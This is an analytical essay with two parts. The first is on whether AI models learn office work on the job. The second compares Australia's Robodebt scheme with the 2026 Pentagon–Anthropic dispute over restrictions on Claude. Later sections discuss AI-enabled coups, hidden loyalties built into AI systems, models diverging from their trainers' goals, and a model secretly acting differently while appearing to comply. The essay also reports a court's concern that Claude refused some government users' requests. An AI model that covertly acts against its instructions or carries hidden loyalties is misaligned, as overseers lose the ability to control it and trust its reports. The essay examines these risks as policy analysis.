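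*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round on 17 November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. The lack of passes is partly due to Epoch's choice of tasks, since it had dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began to do it acceptably most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that job.

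The same two models rank in the opposite order on other tests of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step assignments. OpenAI chose which results to announce, and Epoch's set is small and reflects one organisation's taste, so neither ranking is enough to show which model is better at office work.

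Epoch's test mostly measures skills the models already had, because they do not return to a task after feedback. The exception is the graphic design task, in which Fable 5.1 had to learn Epoch's style from many examples. Its chart was cluttered with far too much information, while an Epoch designer's was clean. The designer already knew the house style, though, so a newly hired designer given the same examples would have been a fairer comparison. Hong and colleagues found that the models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding.

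If the two rounds used the same tasks, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in under a month. Claude improved because Anthropic released a new version, presumably without using Epoch's feedback, whereas an employee who improved that fast would have done so by working at Epoch and listening to criticism.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get easy questions right every time. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right over repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Each of the five had managed every group at least once, so they could do these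 tasks, but not reliably.

The questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of five models from the spring had got wrong in four tries. Models have also been improving quickly on this material. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports significant progress by the leading models in the preceding six months.

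The exam doesn't test learning, since each question stands alone and the model gets no feedback. But its results bear on whether a model can be trusted to teach itself. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that misreads a chart may also copy the wrong figure into its notes.

### Is rereading notes enough?

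Notes have several advantages as a way for a model to learn. A model rereads all its notes every time, which no employee does, and a manager can inspect, correct or delete a note. Firms can also give one copy's lesson to a thousand others overnight and move it to a different model next year, which they cannot do with a retiring accountant's knowledge. Adding a note does not overwrite the model's other abilities, as further training can. Zhu and colleagues' results show that a model can apply a note's lesson to cases the note's author never saw.

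Sceptics reply that notes store instructions but don't build lasting skill. After a year, an accountant reads a ledger faster than at the start and notices that an entry looks odd before being able to say why. Some of this skill never gets into a manual because the accountant couldn't put it into words. A year of notes gives a model more to read but doesn't change the model itself. The model also has to divide its attention among the notes and recognise which one applies, and this recognition already went wrong in SkillsBench with files the model had written itself. Tao and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that because the model stays fixed, the gains cannot exceed what a written procedure can express.

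The disagreement is about how much of a job people can put into words. Refined procedures raised success a great deal in work that a program can mark, such as mathematics. Epoch's graphics suggest they may help less when the job depends on judgement, because the models had plenty of examples to reread and still missed the style. Hong also found that models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people. This is a concern for learning from past attempts, because a model that can't recognise better work has few useful lessons to write down.

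I think notes will probably be enough for much routine office work, such as processing claims by fixed rules, if somebody checks the notes. They are a poor substitute for experience in jobs where the standard for good work is hard to state. This could change if developers find a way to update a model's weights safely during use. Firms can already do a partial version of this by fine-tuning a model on their own records.

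### What counts as learning the job

Spreadsheets, memos and reports fill the training data, so office work in general fails the novelty check. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-6.2 to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. One firm's way of doing things can still be new. Some of SkillsBench's procedures came from public collections that a model may have read, so they may not be new, though any benefit from having read them would also have raised the model's score when it wasn't given the procedures.

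The models need little practice by machine standards. They had one marked attempt in EvoClawBench and at most four drafts in Tao and colleagues' experiment, fewer than many employees would need. But they processed an average of 8.7 million tokens for each refined procedure, much of it presumably repeated material, and how many practice tasks they did in training is not public.

The source of the solution varies more here than in the other cases. In SkillsBench, human experts supplied the solution and the model applied it. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the student model wrote the procedure, but a stronger model steered the practice. Tao and colleagues' system did the most on its own. It started from a blank template and received only marks as feedback, although people had designed the tasks and the marking.

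Reliability is still too low for unsupervised work. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, the same performance would mean about 91% correct on any single attempt. One of the questions asks how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. If an analyst gave a different answer to that question one day in ten, somebody would need to check all of the analyst's figures.

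Written procedures survive the end of a session, so these systems pass the retention check in a limited sense. Studies have mostly looked at one handover, from a practice session to a new session. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work up to May 2026 and found no test of whether a procedure kept improving over several rounds of feedback. Zhu and colleagues mention a newer test, ContinualSkillBench, which presents tasks in a fixed order so that earlier lessons can help with later ones. Nobody has yet published a comparison of a model and a new employee over their first six months in the same job.

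## Government use: Robodebt and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some people worry less about what an AI system might do on its own than about what a government might do with it. For them, a system's ability to learn skills it was never trained on matters only if it gives officials a power that simpler software does not. In its Robodebt scheme, Australia's government did great harm with very simple software. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent most of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic over how the department could use a general model.

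### Robodebt

Australia pays income support fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's income for the whole tax year evenly over 26 fortnights. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains that the government compared this average with the income people had reported while on the payment and based a debt on the difference.

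Suppose a student receives a payment of $500 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and earns nothing. She then leaves the payment and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the second half, or $26,000 in all. Averaged over the year, that is $1,000 a fortnight. To simplify the real rules, assume the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar a recipient earns above $150 a fortnight.

| First 13 fortnights | What happened | What averaging implies |
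|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Payment due per fortnight | $500 | $75 |
| Payment received per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $425 |
| Total debt | $0 | $5,525 |

The student reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Averaging treated wages she earned after leaving the payment as income from the months when she was on it. The same calculation gives the right answer for somebody who earns $1,000 every fortnight, so a test on people with steady jobs would not have revealed the fault.

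Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report on income averaging for the Royal Commission, argues in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many people on these payments are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are one example, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017.

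Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is about $4,300 each. The scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. A tribunal that reviews government decisions repeatedly ruled against averaging, but each ruling dealt with one person's debt and left the formula in place. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

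The Royal Commission, a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the preface, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes writes that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method got into government, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. She found it remarkable how little interest officials had taken in whether the scheme was legal, and how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers who wanted savings.

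### What Anthropic refused

Robodebt's formula could only be used to calculate welfare debts, whereas Claude, Anthropic's language model, has so many uses that the company and the Pentagon could not agree on which ones the contract should allow.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision.

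In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he said Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, considering the harm a mistake might cause.

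Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides were sincere, they were arguing about who should have the right to decide, not about any planned operation.

Hegseth put the Pentagon's case to Amodei at a meeting on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from Pentagon work, or compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government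 direct private industry.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

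### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. The dates below come mainly from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and Judge Lin's order.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and in Washington |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation |
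| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the second designation by 2 votes to 1 |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case |
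| 18 November | The government asks them to refuse |

In the last step, the government urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days after Foretek's article, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

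Congress wrote the first law in 2010 to keep out suppliers through whom "an adversary" might sabotage military systems. Michael had argued in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Lin found no evidence for this. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the model's weights do not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. To update the model, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

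Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The timing supports her, since Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument had reached the newspapers. On the other hand, Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety rules for years without penalty, and the government acted only when the company rejected the contract clause.

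The majority in Washington found that second explanation more convincing. It was also applying a different law, from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the 2018 law does not require one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did require a bad motive.

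The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused some requests from government users. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The refusals are weaker evidence than this suggests. According to Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Even so, a military buyer has reason to worry that a model could refuse at a bad moment, whatever its supplier's intentions.

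Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the ruling is broad. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could by itself restrict military operations, even if the company cannot access the model afterwards. On this reading, any supplier that trains its model to refuse certain orders could become a supply chain risk.

Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government and with contractors on civilian work, but the Pentagon remains free to exclude the company. The department has signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department was also deploying leading models tuned for military use.

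### Harm without any learning

Robodebt shows that a government can do great harm with software that learns nothing. Its formula was a division, a subtraction and a payment rule that any clerk could apply. This argument does not depend on any of the five checks. Even the reliability check, in its usual sense, would not have detected a problem, because the software did the same calculation in the same way every time. The scheme did harm because officials had chosen the wrong calculation and the government had the power to collect the money.

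Someone worried mainly about the misuse of power therefore has no reason to wait for evidence of general learning. The protections that Robodebt's victims needed would apply equally to a spreadsheet or a language model. They include a duty to prove a debt before collecting it, and appeals whose results bind the whole scheme, not just one case.

Robodebt's narrowness did limit it, however. It could only raise welfare debts, so a minister who wanted to put pressure on some other group would have had to commission another system. Its mistake was also easy to demonstrate. Whiteford could explain it using only the formula and ordinary facts about students' working lives, and a tribunal member could check a debt by hand. Officials who use a language model to assess claims may not be able to say exactly why it judged two similar people differently.

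A modern model might also have caught the mistake. If officials had given it the student's payslips and the benefit rules, it could have used the actual income for each fortnight and found no debt. But the same officials could have told it to use the average instead.

### One purchase, many uses

The second argument is that a general model lets an agency add new uses just by giving it instructions. The Australian government had to develop Robodebt as a project, propose it in a budget, run a pilot and expand it in later budgets. Each step gave politicians, journalists and lawyers a chance to ask questions, although too few did.

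Suppose instead that a benefits agency buys a language model to summarise the letters it receives, and an official later asks the same model to list everybody whose letter criticised the minister. The agency has not bought a new system or hired anyone, so rules that require a privacy review for each new system may not apply. Rules that list approved uses would cover this case, but somebody would have to notice the new instruction to enforce them.

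The Pentagon's use of Claude grew in a similar way. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reprints a BBC report that staff used it for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. Much of this happened inside Maven Smart System, a data platform that Palantir runs. The range of work shows how hard it would be to draw up a complete list of uses in advance. It is not evidence that any use broke a rule, and Anthropic had agreed to most such uses.

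Anthropic's two restrictions were weak protection against a buyer who chose to ignore them. Lin found that they were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The monitoring software in Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but it cannot stop a request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Only refusals trained into the model could have directly stopped a violation. Without them, Anthropic would have had to learn of a violation from an official or a journalist.

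A buyer may also not know everything a general model can do, as Anthropic's own surprise at the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview suggests. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each Claude model before it goes into service, using prompts that imitate real tasks. These tests are good at showing whether the model can do what the testers have in mind, but they are likely to miss abilities nobody thought to test for.

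Much of this argument requires only that models have a broad range of skills. Sorting letters by their attitude to a minister is well within what language models practise in training, so whether the skill is new hardly matters to a critic who ends up on the list. Novelty matters for the part about unknown abilities, because a buyer could plan for every skill if a model had only those its developer had trained on purpose.

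The checks on experience and on the source of the solution matter more, because they show how many people have to help with a new use. If a robot company needs hundreds of hours of recordings for each task, or experts must write a harness for each job, a new use leaves a record in budgets and schedules, and other people know about it. If the model can work out the job from a page of instructions, one official can start a new use alone.

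### Why unreliability is not much protection

One reply is that models remain unreliable on unfamiliar work. Even with expert instructions, the best model failed about a third of its attempts at SkillsBench's office and technical tests, so an agency that improvised new uses would often get bad results. This should discourage officials when the mistakes would hurt their own agency, as when a navy that lets an unreliable system choose targets could sink its own ships.

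Errors in surveillance usually harm people other than those running the system. Suppose a government uses a model to search the messages of ten million people for 1,000 members of a banned group. The model recognises 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It finds 900 members but also flags about 100,000 other people, so more than 99% of those on the list are innocent. A careful police force would discard the list, but a government that wanted to frighten people might find it useful. The 100,000 would then have to prove their innocence, much as Robodebt's victims had to disprove their debts.

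Unreliability therefore makes an elaborate secret operation less likely to succeed, but it makes ordinary administration more likely to hurt people at random. Robodebt ran for more than four years, even though its method was wrong for a large class of people, because its mistakes brought in money.

If models became reliable enough, Amodei's stated objection to autonomous weapons would lose much of its force, but his main objection to surveillance would become stronger, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is more effective for monitoring people.

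### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the third argument, that a small group could seize or keep power without the consent of the people a government depends on if AI systems could do their jobs. A ruler who wants to break the law needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to keep records and collect taxes, and technicians to keep everything running. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

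Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders might have AI workers loyal to them personally rather than to the law, that somebody might build hidden loyalties into systems other people trust, and that a few people might have sole access to much better AI than everybody else. They recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of advanced capabilities.

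This argument requires a much more capable system than the last one did. To replace an official, a model must handle the unexpected parts of the job as well as the routine ones (the novelty check). It must be reliable without supervision, because supervisors are people who can refuse. It must also carry lessons from one month to the next (retention). No system had met all three requirements by late 2026. None of the models in Epoch AI's November test reached the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. Soldiers will probably be harder to replace than clerks, since the best language model in one set of tests on real robot arms failed more than half the time.

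But a model can make leaks less likely even if it is only good enough to replace most of a government's staff. Suppose a surveillance programme needs 1,000 analysts to read messages, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of going to the press. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. If a model does the reading and 50 people supervise it, the chance falls to about 22%. People's decisions are not independent, since one refusal encourages others, but having fewer people involved clearly still lowers the chance.

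The law also has less to forbid when surveillance takes a lot of labour. A rule that lets officials read any public post does little harm if somebody has to read each one. At ten seconds per post, 100 million posts would keep about 140 people busy for a year. A language model removes the need for that labour, but the rule stays the same. This is one way to understand Amodei's claim that existing law was not written for AI surveillance. Such surveillance only requires a model to read reliably and cheaply, not to have skills it was never trained on.

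Robodebt is a reason not to rely too heavily on human refusal. People designed the scheme, defended it and kept it going for years, and Holmes was struck by how willing many of them were. Officials are more likely to refuse when they can see whom they are hurting, and they had little chance to when averaging income for hundreds of thousands of strangers.

### Institutions and slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to doubt that such changes will come quickly. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology and are rightly cautious where mistakes could have serious consequences. Meanwhile, courts, regulators, auditors and professional standards continue to operate. A ministry that wanted to replace its staff with AI would have to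 deal with employment law, old computer systems and auditors who expect a named person to be responsible for each decision.

The Pentagon's experience partly supports the view that organisations replace systems, and people, more slowly than their leaders announce. Hegseth ordered Claude removed within six months, but it took more than seven. The BBC quotes Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, as saying such systems "are not just plug and play".

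The same delay should worry anyone who hopes to remove a system after finding a problem with it. Staff were still using Claude in early autumn, although the president had banned it in February and the secretary had called it a threat. A court that ordered an agency to stop using a model could face the same difficulty.

The courts checked the government in this dispute, and faster than they had in Australia. Lin suspended the government's measures 27 days after Trump announced them, and the government complied with her order for months. But the appeals court declined in April to interfere with military purchasing during a war, and in September it gave the Pentagon most of what it wanted. Judges tend to defer to governments on national security, so legal checks are weakest where they matter most to the argument about coups. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis,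 and their account of slow adoption is much more persuasive for welfare offices than for armies at war.

### A tool and a danger in itself

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involves both the fear that a government will do something terrible with a system that follows its orders and the fear that the system will do something nobody ordered. Robodebt raises only the first, because a formula cannot depart from what its programmers wrote. With Claude both are possible. Lin lists among the undisputed facts that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk is higher when they act without supervision.

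The remedies for these fears conflict. People who fear the government want a model that refuses unlawful orders, as the KGB officers did, while people who fear the model want it to obey those in charge and let them switch it off, because a model that can reject a bad order can also reject a good one. The court majority in Washington had a practical version of the second fear, that a model would stop working in the middle of a battle, and it treated Claude's trained refusals as a defect. If other courts follow this reasoning, suppliers will have a commercial reason to provide the military with models that refuse less.

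A partial solution is to distinguish open refusal from secret action. If a model declines to select a target and reports that it has declined, people still make the decision and can do the job another way, but they lose that control if it pretends to comply and secretly does something else. Open refusal can still lead to deaths if soldiers have come to depend on the model, so commanders would need to know before an operation what it will and won't do. The Pentagon's tests could find this out for the uses that testers foresee.

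Both fears grow as a model becomes a better general learner, because a government can use it for more purposes and the model can make more kinds of mistakes.

### Who decides what is lawful

Elected governments have a strong claim to decide how to use what they buy, because voters can remove a president but did not elect Amodei. Joel Thayer makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority in Washington making a similar point, that it is the president and the secretary "who must determine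 how best to balance the competing risks".

This claim is stronger against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations than against one that declines certain work from the start. The two sides dispute which kind Anthropic was. Michael said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any say over operations beyond its two written restrictions, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin said the department was free to choose its suppliers but had broken the law by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, with measures that went far beyond ending a contract.

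An "any lawful use" clause also protects people only as well as a country can determine what is lawful. Robodebt began as an elected government's budget measure, and the tribunals' rulings did not end it. A supplier bound by that clause could not have objected to Robodebt until the government itself backed down, more than four years after the scheme began.

Congress could settle the main question by writing the two restrictions, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, into law. They would then apply to every supplier's models, including those from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and elected representatives would make the decision. The Pentagon says it wants neither, so such a law would restrict it little. Legislators would still have to define both terms precisely enough for a court to apply them, and somebody outside the department would need access to its records to check that it complied.
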